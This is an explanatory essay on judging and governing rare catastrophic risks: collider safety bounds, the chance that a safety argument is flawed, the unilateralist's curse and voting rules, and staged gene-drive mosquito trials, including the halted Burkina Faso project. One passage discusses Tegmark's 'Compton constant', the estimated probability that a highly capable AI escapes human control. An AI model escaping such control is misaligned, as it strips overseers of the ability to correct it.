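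In a 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined three arguments. First, several physical theories predict that black holes would evaporate rapidly. Second, a stable black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably keep its electric charge, so ordinary matter would stop it, and the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety. Third, if stable black holes did not keep their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. This case is much stronger than the one made in 2003 because the second and third arguments do not depend on evaporation.

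### A bound is not an estimate

The cosmic-ray argument yields a bound that the risk probably does not exceed. Similarly, an inspector who knows only that 300 lorries have crossed a bridge safely can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of collapse on each crossing is below about 1 per cent. The bridge may well be strong enough for a million lorries. The 1 per cent figure depends on the number of crossings counted and would fall to 0.1 per cent after 3,000 safe crossings.

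Now suppose that a collider review reports a bound of 1 in 5,000 and, after collecting better data, one of 1 in 50,000. Multiplied by eight billion people, the ceiling on expected deaths falls from 1.6 million to 160,000, although nobody has changed the machine. If 1 in 50,000 were the actual probability, almost nobody would accept it for the sake of an experiment. As a bound, it is consistent with a risk of zero. (The 1999 bound for RHIC works out at no more than 16 expected deaths a year.)

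Physicists complain, with some reason, that the public mistakes an upper bound on a risk for an estimate of it. Johnson agrees that this is a mistake but thinks a bound can reasonably stand in for the risk, especially when the benefit is hard to specify. If the applicant has to prove that the risk is below a set limit, the bound is the right number to compare with that limit. A bound of 1 in 50,000 would then mean that nobody has yet ruled out an expected toll of 160,000 deaths, and that the applicant should provide better evidence.

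### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a very low bound is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Ord and colleagues express this in a formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is right. Suppose that risk is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The case where the argument is right then adds almost exactly 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷. The total is about a hundred times the reported figure.

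| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk given a flaw | Total risk | Expected deaths among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | none | – | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | about 800 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 800 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | about 8,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.10 × 10⁻⁹ | about 9 |

In the third row, the physicists' calculated risk is a million times smaller, but the total barely changes. At a conference in Oxford, Mangano estimated that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance that a certain white dwarf would have survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is so much larger that a decision-maker learns almost nothing more from 10⁻⁴⁰ than from 10⁻¹⁵.

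Ord and colleagues use the record of past mistakes to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model built on that theory, or in the calculations. One statistical study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The 1999 strangelet paper needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. Nuclear physicists made a serious modelling mistake in the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test when they neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

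These rates are only rough guides. Errors in medical papers are weak evidence about a physics argument that dozens of hostile readers have checked, and many errors don't change the conclusion. Johnson goes too far in suggesting a chance of 1 in 10. He bases it on the share of statistical results in two leading journals that contained errors, but those were mostly slips in rounding and copying. The safety margin also matters. An error in the bomb's energy as large as the one at Bravo would not have threatened an argument with a safety factor of 10²⁶, but it could threaten one with a factor of two.

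### Estimating the risk given a flaw

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. In the table, lowering it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ removes nearly all the extra risk, so the result depends largely on the number with the least evidence behind it.

A reviewer can still narrow down the chance of disaster by listing what else would have to be true. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter must be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider must make a negatively charged clump of it, and that clump must react readily enough with ordinary matter. If each condition had a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. These probabilities are judgements, but physicists can debate them one at a time. They should make each judgement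 assuming that the safety argument has failed, which may mean that they understand the physics less well than they thought.

Independent arguments also help. If three arguments each had a 1 per cent chance of being flawed and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a million. If all three relied on an assumption that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that all three were flawed would be at least 1 in 1,000. Adding a fourth argument that relied on the same assumption would not lower the chance that all of them were flawed below 1 in 1,000.

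Some physicists reject the whole exercise. CERN's chief science officer, Jos Engelen, pointed out that quantum mechanics gives a pen a tiny chance of falling through a table, although it never happens, and another physicist joked that the LHC had a minuscule chance of producing dragons. Johnson replies that critics were worried because published theory suggested a specific way for the collider to make black holes, not because of this kind of chance. Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it.

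Bethe's reply, that ignition is not a matter of probabilities, is better. A calculation showing that energy losses exceed gains shows that ignition is physically impossible and gives no probability. But Bethe could still have made a mistake, and an official who could not follow the physics would have had to allow for that. Bethe seems to have accepted something similar in practice, since his 1946 article called a fresh and detailed examination "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb.

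Ord and colleagues acknowledge that they may be mistaken too. In their example in the fourth row of the table, they raise a reported risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Even someone 90 per cent sure that their method is wrong should still put the risk at about 10⁻⁷, because a 10 per cent chance that it is 10⁻⁶ adds far more to the estimate than a 90 per cent chance that it is 10⁻⁹.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

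Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who also campaigns for AI safety, has asked AI companies to calculate the risk of catastrophe, as the bomb's designers did. In a 2025 paper, he and three students defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He told The Guardian that he had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hopes that if companies calculate the constant themselves and reach a consensus, it will create the political will for global safety rules.

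Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could do their calculation for the bomb because they knew the energy that each reaction would release, had a physical upper limit on how often nuclei could react, and could compare gains and losses in the same units. Nobody has an accepted equation for loss of control over an AI. Researchers do not agree on how to measure an AI's ability to escape or its overseers' ability to stop it, and the outcome would also depend on how the AI was trained and how people responded. There is also no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because nature has no past cases of such a loss of control.

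The flawed-argument formula applies to high estimates too. If there is an even chance that the model behind the 90 per cent figure is wrong, the total risk could be anywhere between 45 and 95 per cent, depending on the risk in that case. This is still alarming, but the range comes almost entirely from the risk if the model is wrong, which the model cannot estimate. Companies could usefully publish their estimates and assumptions, so that others could see where they disagree. But a regulator could not treat the result as it would treat a bound from physics, and AI developers' own policies mostly set thresholds for what an AI system can do rather than for estimated risk.

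### Who sets the limit, and who reviews

Physicists can estimate the chance of a disaster, but physics does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Ord and colleagues use a limit of 1,000 expected deaths purely as an illustration. The worked example above, with about 800 expected deaths, would be within that limit but over a limit of 100. CERN avoided choosing a limit. When John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on its safety report, gave his colleagues a talk on the subject in 2008, a listener remarked that Ellis had "very wisely" not used the word "probability", and he agreed. Engelen said that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero, which would make a limit unnecessary.

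The people who run an experiment gain most from going ahead, while everyone shares the danger. A body that answers to the people at risk should therefore set the limit on acceptable risk before anyone knows the result of the calculation. Otherwise the limit may end up just above whatever the calculation produces. In Buck's account, the figure for the bomb came out "slightly less" than Compton's limit, which modern safety reviewers would find suspicious.

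Finding independent reviewers is harder. Johnson reports that all five members of CERN's safety group for the LHC came from its own theory division. One of them was Mangano, whose co-author Giddings was expecting a visiting post at CERN while they wrote their paper. Ellis later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". Recruiting from outside would have helped only a little, since about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and many of the rest know them. The bomb's reviewers were no more independent. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) records that Konopinski suggested tritium as a fuel at the same Berkeley meeting, so he was helping to develop fusion while checking whether it could spread by accident.

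Reviewers with no financial interest can still repeat each other's mistakes. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, said that the designers had missed a simple balance of forces and that nobody had caught the error in four engineering reviews. To be independent, reviewers therefore need different methods and assumptions as well as different employers. Ord and colleagues recommend that a "blue team" assess the risk objectively while a "red team" tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two teams then criticise each other. Johnson suggests that judges hearing lawsuits against the colliders put more trust in short, simple arguments, because these leave experts less room for wishful choices.

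Outsiders may know less than insiders but ask questions that insiders have stopped asking. Before the American bomb tests of 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman warned that an underwater explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he was wrong about the sea, but he also objected that the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. Bethe's public explanation appeared the same month officials forwarded Bridgman's letter to the head of the Manhattan Project. When the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga challenged the LHC's safety case, Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points. Requiring reviewers to answer every serious objection in writing would have cost CERN very little compared with the price of the machine.

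Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom could find mistakes in the collider reports because anyone could read them. The wartime calculations on igniting the atmosphere were secret, so before the Trinity test only people inside the project could have caught an error.

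## Whose agreement should be required

People can read the same safety evidence and disagree about whether it is good enough. When they do, the approval rule settles whether the action goes ahead. The rule matters even if everyone is honest and careful, because it determines whose mistakes can affect the decision.

### When any one party can act

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations that each have a 90 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a project would do good. If the project would do harm, any one of them could carry it out, and they judge independently, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten judge correctly and a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead.

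This tendency for harmful actions to go ahead too often is the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model it with *N* agents who all want to act only if the action's true value is positive. No agent can see the true value. Each one sees it plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. If the action is harmful, let *p* be the chance that one agent's error is large enough to make it look good. That agent holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that someone acts is therefore:

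P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In their main example, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An action with a true value of −1 looks good to an agent only if the error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time. With five agents, the probability that the action looks good to at least one of them is 1 − 0.8413⁵, or 57.8 per cent. With twenty, the number of nations in their aerosol example, it is 96.8 per cent.

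Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the party that acts alone is the one with the highest estimate of the action's value, and that estimate is usually too high even when the average is about right.

Under the unilateralist's curse, one party can undo a decision that several governments have each made. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it was a mistake, but the magazine made the decision for everyone.

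### Majority, supermajority or everyone

The same model can compare approval rules for five parties. In the last column of the table, half the variance in each party's error comes from a source they all share, such as a flawed study they have all read.

| Who must agree | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial action (+1) goes ahead | Harmful action goes ahead, errors partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
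| Any one | 57.8% | 99.99% | 41% |
| Three of five | 3.1% | 96.9% | 11% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 81.9% | 5% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42.2% | 1.5% |

Requiring unanimity stops nearly every harmful action, but it also stops 57.8 per cent of beneficial ones. Harmful actions go ahead at that same rate when any one party can act, because unanimity leaves the decision to the most pessimistic party instead of the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues therefore treat a veto as another form of the curse. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, although some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good.

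If half of all proposals are worth +1 and half −1, the average gain per proposal is 0.21 both when any one party can act and when all must agree. It is 0.47 under majority rule, close to the 0.5 that perfect judgement would achieve.

This calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a harmful irreversible action may be far worse than a missed opportunity. If the parties are still right 84.1 per cent of the time, a simple majority remains the best of these rules until the harm from a bad action is about 5 times the benefit from a good one. Four out of five is then best up to about 150 times, and unanimity from there up to about 4,200 times. Beyond that, even five votes out of five are not enough evidence to go ahead.

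The protection weakens when the parties share their errors. If half the variance in their errors is common to all five, a harmful action wins a majority 11 per cent of the time, up from 3.1 per cent when the errors are independent, and wins unanimous approval about 150 times as often. If their errors are identical, the parties always vote the same way, so the harmful action passes under every rule 15.9 per cent of the time, as often as it would with a single party deciding.

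### The cost of reaching agreement

The model assumes that voting takes no time or effort. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock dropped this assumption in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), where they asked what majority a rational person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they would be on. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm this person can expect from being overruled, reaching zero under unanimity, but it also increases the time and effort needed to reach a decision. The best rule minimizes the total burden from both.

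Suppose that ten countries must choose a rule, and that getting *k* of them to agree takes *k*² units of effort. If each extra country whose consent is needed reduces the expected harm from being overruled by 12 units, the total of effort and harm is *k*² + 12(10 − *k*), which is lowest at six countries. The best number rises to eight if the reduction is 16, and to all ten if it is above 19. More dangerous decisions therefore justify larger majorities, even if negotiations take longer.

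Buchanan and Tullock also conjectured, as Miller and Vanberg (2014) put it, that decision costs increase with the size of the group, and that stricter rules raise them more sharply in larger groups. Probability supports this. If each party independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a proposal, a group of seven will agree unanimously 93 per cent of the time, but the 193 members of the United Nations will do so only 14 per cent of the time. Bargaining makes agreement even harder, since a country whose consent is essential can refuse a proposal it likes until the others pay it to agree.

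Buchanan and Tullock's account is less convincing when inaction is also dangerous. In their scheme, unanimity protects everyone from being overruled. But if one country can veto a plan to cool the planet, it can in effect overrule another that faces deadly heat and wants the plan to go ahead. The calculation should include the harm to that second country, which would reduce the size of the best majority to require.

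### The principle of conformity

Many global decisions have no body that could put them to a vote. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a principle of conformity for well-meaning parties who could each take or block an action alone. Under this principle, each party should become less likely to act or block alone, by enough to remove the unilateralist's curse if everyone followed the same policy. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

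Sharing information is the best remedy where it works. If five parties pool their estimates and act on the average, a harmful action goes ahead only 1.3 per cent of the time and a beneficial one 98.7 per cent. A majority vote is less reliable because it records whether each party is for or against the action, but not how strongly. The parties may not know of each other, though, and they may still disagree after sharing everything. Sometimes the information is also dangerous to share. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and cannot consult widely about publishing their discovery without revealing it.

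A party can also discount its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, which implies that everyone else's estimate was lower. It should therefore value the action on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true values of actions vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them. An agent on its own should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only above about 1. If four agents all use that threshold, an action worth −1 goes ahead about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they all act on any estimate above zero. An action worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

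Few people can do this calculation, and it depends on knowing how many others could act. The third remedy, deferring to the group, lets a party hold back while still believing that the others are wrong. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may decide, a harmful action goes ahead 15.9 per cent of the time, which is the error rate of one person. A real majority vote does better. Where no vote is possible, each party can choose to act only if it believes that most of the others would approve, which works as long as optimists realise that they are optimists.

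Following existing laws is the simplest form of deference, but if all scientists just follow their own country's laws, the most permissive country decides for the world. The parties can instead create a new procedure together, as American microbiologists did in the 1970s when they paused some genetic research until they had agreed on safety rules.

### Would rational parties need a vote?

The curse depends on each party taking its own impression at face value. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post that applies an earlier game-theoretic result about juries, examines what perfectly rational parties would do instead. Suppose several scientists share a goal, and each has a private impression, 75 per cent reliable, of whether publishing a paper would do good. A scientist with a favourable impression realises that their own choice to publish matters only if all the others stay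 silent. If that silence means the others all have unfavourable impressions, the paper is probably harmful, so this scientist should stay silent too.

But the others can reason in the same way. If everyone would stay silent regardless, their silence provides no information, and the scientist should trust the favourable impression again and publish. The scientists can reach a stable strategy only by leaving part of the decision to chance. With 15 scientists, each one with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent.

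Under this policy, a harmful paper gets published about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone acts on their first impression, but a beneficial paper goes unpublished 18 per cent of the time. If the scientists held a majority vote, either mistake would happen less than 2 per cent of the time. Perfect rationality without communication is therefore a poor substitute for a vote, at least when each party has only a favourable or unfavourable impression to go on.

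### How people behave in experiments

People are more cautious than the simplest version of the model assumes, but not cautious enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios in which any one of several people could make a risky event happen. In others, members of the public played games for money. Everyone in a group had the same goal but different information about how to achieve it.

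Participants often acted when their own information suggested that acting was only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. They also sometimes held back when acting looked worthwhile, because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. The first tendency was usually stronger, so the groups acted too often. Reluctance to take responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

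*Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of the fifth experiment, describes one of the games. One of two boxes held a prize of either a cent or a dollar. The group opened box A unless at least one player chose box B. Each player received a private hint about which box held the prize and knew how likely the hint was to be right. By the formulas Baldava fitted to the data, players in groups of three wanted to be about 76 per cent sure before choosing box B, close to the best threshold of 75. In groups of 40 they wanted to be about 77 per cent sure, but the best threshold was about 96. Players therefore barely allowed for how many others could act.

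Games played for a dollar and responses to imagined scenarios are weak evidence of how a government would behave, but the results suggest that a binding rule would help most when many parties could each cause the harm. A handful of leaders who each know they could start a catastrophe may restrain themselves to some extent. Hundreds of laboratories that could each publish a dangerous technique are less likely to show restraint, because each has little idea how many others are making the same choice.

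### The case for acting alone

People have often made progress by ignoring what their peers thought. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. In the 2013 version of their paper, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

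They offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. Scholars in past centuries may also have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse helped offset that bias. If the bias has since weakened, removing the curse would now help, but removing it could make things worse where people still defer too much. The mavericks may also have been lucky. If most of them were in effect betting that science would be beneficial, their successes count as one winning bet rather than thousands.

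In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein (2020) argues that people still face strong pressure not to act alone, because they want to fit in, they are loyal to their friends, and institutions punish dissenters. He thinks a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to its specific dangers. He says people already understand the dangers well in areas such as weapons technology.

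Hornbein's examples do little to support acting alone when the action is irreversible. Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, opposed people who did not share their goals, so the model, which assumes shared goals, does not apply to them. Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, fits the model better, but if he had been wrong, the doctors could have stopped washing them. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, helped to prevent an irreversible act. The idea that people always understand the dangers in advance is also doubtful, as Austin's rabbits show. If a unilateral action had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so history is bound to make acting alone look better than it is.

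Hornbein is more convincing about ordinary innovation. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but points out that many institutions already allow for over-optimistic individuals. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Markets similarly benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of enormous harm, for new technologies, and in areas with little effective regulation. His example is leaded petrol, introduced in the 1920s, when governments were not equipped to control pollution. This limits the case for a compulsory vote to a small part of human activity, but that part includes most irreversible global decisions.

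### Who gets a vote

The principle seems to give the wrong answer in the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought nobody should. Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among those officials, but he might well have gone ahead if the imagined vote had included the American public or opponents of the war abroad. The result of any approval rule therefore depends on who votes as well as how many must agree.

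**Those able to act** are usually easy to identify, and they are the ones who must hold back if the vote goes against them. But they are not a fair sample of opinion. Suppose twenty countries consider building aircraft to spray aerosols. Fifteen decide the idea is harmful and never build any. The other five build them, and four of those five favour spraying. A vote among those able to act would pass by four to one, but a vote among all twenty would fail by sixteen to four.

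**Experts** make smaller errors. Halving each party's typical error in the model reduces the chance that a harmful action wins a majority from 3.1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. But experts in the same field tend to share assumptions, and their careers may depend on the research continuing. According to Naked Capitalism's *For Science That Comes With Risks, a Key Question* (2024), small groups of scientists, executives or bureaucrats often decide in private which risks are acceptable in pathogen research, AI and solar geoengineering. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* finds that in three earlier cases, including nuclear secrecy and forensic technologies, technical experts tried to define the public interest but were never the only ones with a say.

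**Everyone affected** has the strongest moral claim to a vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three parties able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions who would feel the effects are against. A vote among the three would pass, which seems wrong. But a vote among everyone affected has problems too. If aerosols slightly improved the weather for six billion people and ruined the harvests of one billion, a majority would probably vote for them. Giving each region a veto would protect the farmers but lead to the mistakes that come with unanimity. It may also be unclear who would be affected until the research is complete, and if the decision is about releasing dangerous information, voters cannot see what they are voting on. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that those who know the secret could imagine how an informed public would vote on releasing it.

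Future people may have more at stake than anyone alive, but they can take part only through representatives whom living people choose. Wales has a commissioner for future generations who can advise public bodies and review what they do, but cannot block their decisions. A representative with one vote among many would rarely change the result, while one with a veto could block any decision. The representative would also have to guess what future people will want, including whether they would prefer that the present generation act or wait.

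It may also be reasonable to exclude parties that could act but won't agree to be bound by the decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting the fifth nation vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others without accepting the same limits. Excluding it also gives it a reason to commit to abiding by the result.

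Excluding the fifth nation would not make the world much safer, however. In the model, a harmful project goes ahead 3.1 per cent of the time if all five nations accept the majority's decision. If one of them will act on its own judgement regardless, the figure rises to 17 per cent, whether or not that nation has a vote.

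## Testing in stages before full release

A council that must approve or reject a whole project at once has to judge all its effects in advance. Staged release makes this easier by splitting one irreversible decision into several smaller ones, and the early ones may be easy to undo. The project begins in containment and moves to wider trials, and the council decides after each stage whether to continue.

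In the worked example on the value of waiting, an action had a 0.6 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.4 chance of losing 120, so acting at once had an expected value of 12. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale would show which outcome to expect, and ignore the cost of delay. A bad outcome would then lose only 12, and the staged plan would be worth 60 − 4.8 = 55.2. But if a bad outcome could spread from the trial to full scale, the loss would again be 120 and the staged plan would be worth 12, the same as acting at once.

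A stage also needs a stopping rule set in advance and someone with the authority to enforce it. In the four-village example, the closed pond contains the carp, and the villages measure how much food the carp eat and how many young survive. But the villages never agreed what count would be too high, so the village with the clogged harbour, which wants the carp, could call almost any result encouraging. They could agree, for example, that the trial ends if more than 50 young survive a summer. Someone from outside that village should have the authority to drain the pond if the count passes 50.

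### Why a small gene drive release may not stay small

Animals carry most genes in two copies and pass on one of them at random, so a new gene on one chromosome normally reaches about half the offspring. A gene drive raises that share. The best-studied type uses CRISPR, a gene-editing tool in which a guide molecule directs an enzyme to cut DNA at a specific place. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the enzyme cuts the matching place on the other chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all the offspring inherit the drive.

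Let *q* be the share of the relevant chromosomes in a population that carry the drive. If copying always works, a parent passes on the ordinary version only when both of its copies are ordinary, which has probability (1 − *q*)². The drive's share in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)². Starting from 0.1 per cent, it reaches 3 per cent after five generations, 23 per cent after eight, 64 per cent after ten and 98 per cent after twelve. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 0.1 per cent.

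Releasing a tenth as many animals would delay the spread by little more than three generations. Real gene drives spread more slowly, because copying sometimes fails, carriers may have fewer young, and mutations can make chromosomes resistant to the cut. An inspector who found the drive at 3 per cent in the fifth generation might think little was happening.

Researchers want gene drives that can spread because they could help control malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. A drive could reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry the disease or make them unable to transmit it. James, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, expect the most effective drives to establish themselves from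 small releases, at low cost and in places that health services barely reach. If a drive would eventually prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of testing would delay a measure that could save about 61,000 lives a year. A needless stage would therefore do serious harm, but that doesn't make it safe to run a stage without containment.

### The testing pathway

The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) sets out five phases, adapted from earlier World Health Organization guidance on modified mosquitoes.

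| Phase | Work | What keeps the organisms in |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | Choose goals, sites and thresholds for success | No organisms yet |
| 1. Laboratory | Study them in small cages, greenhouses or tanks | Sealed rooms, double doors, traps |
| 2. Field trials | Use large outdoor cages or isolated sites such as islands | Screens, sea, distance or climate |
| 3. Staged release | Make a series of releases in the open | No physical barrier |
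| 4. Surveillance | Monitor after a broad release | No physical barrier |

Researchers move to the next phase only if they meet thresholds chosen in phase 0, and they may also need the approval of regulators and local communities. In the committee's hypothetical example, the drive must reach more than 95 per cent of the target species, interbreeding with related species must stay below 1 per cent over ten generations, and the target population must fall by more than 60 per cent within a year of release. Most of the other thresholds concern performance, delivery and cost. A team that copied the list would know when its product had failed to work, but would need more limits on harm for a proper stopping rule.

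The World Health Organization's newer *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) recommends a similar path, with independent safety review throughout. It makes an exception for drives designed to spread widely and persist indefinitely. Testing these in separate phases may be impossible once they leave the laboratory, and field testing may have to be "a sequence of expanding releases". James and colleagues therefore treat the safety evaluation at the end of laboratory work as a major decision point, as it already is for biocontrol agents (predators or parasites released to control pests).

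If regulators cannot count on stopping the first open trial of such a drive, they should demand nearly the same evidence and agreement for it as for full release. WHO cites a proposed standard that would require, before field testing, a well-reasoned case that the mosquitoes will do no more harm to health than wild ones and no more harm to the ecosystem than conventional mosquito control. WHO also advises a regional process of notification and agreement for mosquitoes that can cross borders on their own.

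Cleaning up after a failed trial would be difficult. The National Academies list traps and insecticide among the ways to end a field trial, but these would have to catch nearly every carrier of a drive that can spread again from a few survivors. A reversal drive could instead spread through the population and overwrite the original drive. Researchers have shown this only in the laboratory, and it would leave the cutting enzyme and its guide in the animals' DNA. It would also mean releasing a second self-spreading organism, so a regulator should not yet count it as a way to end a trial.

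### Designs that restore a stage

Self-limiting designs let regulators keep some of the control they would lose with an ordinary gene drive. Some modified mosquitoes are sterile, while others breed but the modification becomes rarer over time unless people release more. If it starts at 10 per cent and carriers leave a fifth fewer descendants each generation, it falls to about 1 per cent in ten generations. A regulator can end such a trial by forbidding further releases. But someone has to keep breeding and delivering mosquitoes for as long as the protection is needed.

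Researchers can also test parts of a drive without releasing a complete one. In a split drive, they supply the cutting enzyme and the guide separately, so the animals do not carry a working drive unless the pieces recombine, which the National Academies consider a remote possibility. Transmission Zero, a research programme led by Imperial College London, plans to use what Nation's *Gene drive mosquitoes set for 2029 release to fight malaria* calls a static drive source. This would make an antimalarial gene more common without starting a population-wide drive.

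These trials can show whether modified males survive outdoors, find mates and carry the intended trait. They provide much less evidence about what happens when a modification spreads across a continent for years, because they prevent such spread. A good result is therefore a reason to consider the next stage, but only weak evidence that an unlimited drive would be safe.

### What researchers have released, and the stop in Burkina Faso

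Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Releases so far have used other kinds of modified mosquito. The company Oxitec began releasing self-limiting males in the Florida Keys in 2021 (Dreisbach, 2021, *Q&A*). Target Malaria, a research consortium funded partly by the Gates Foundation, released sterile males in Burkina Faso in 2019, according to Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project*.

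Target Malaria's next step in Burkina Faso was a fertile line of mosquitoes without a gene drive, whose offspring are nearly all male and therefore don't bite. In July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies authorised a small release. Target Malaria says an ethics committee and the communities at the field sites also agreed. On 11 August researchers released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). A week later the authorities ordered the team to suspend all its work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project. Officials sealed the facilities and planned to destroy the remaining samples, according to APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*.

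The authorities cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. These are objections to the whole project, which had been running since 2012, rather than findings from one week in one village. A coalition of local groups had campaigned against it, partly because the mosquitoes came from European laboratories, and the military government that took power in 2022 was already revoking the licences of foreign organisations. The authorities had the power to stop the trial, but they were not applying a rule set in advance. This is a serious risk for a sponsor, since years of compliance did not protect the project. But a permit that the government could never withdraw would have left it with no control after the first stage.

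The stop could work only because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. If they had carried one that can spread from a small number of insects, sealing the laboratory a week later would not have stopped it from spreading.

Target Malaria says in *Common questions about gene drive* (2026) that all gene drive research is still taking place under controlled laboratory conditions and that it hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. The Uganda Virus Research Institute is studying the male-bias line in containment. Transmission Zero hopes to begin population-wide trials by 2030. Its antimalarial mosquitoes have blocked the malaria parasite in a contained trial in Africa, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*. African officials and scientists are debating who should decide. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former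 head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants countries to assess the evidence themselves, own the data and keep the final say. He has asked who could halt a release and who would be liable for harm. Ali Tapsoba, who speaks for the coalition in Burkina Faso, wants a moratorium on the research itself.

### What a small aerosol test can measure

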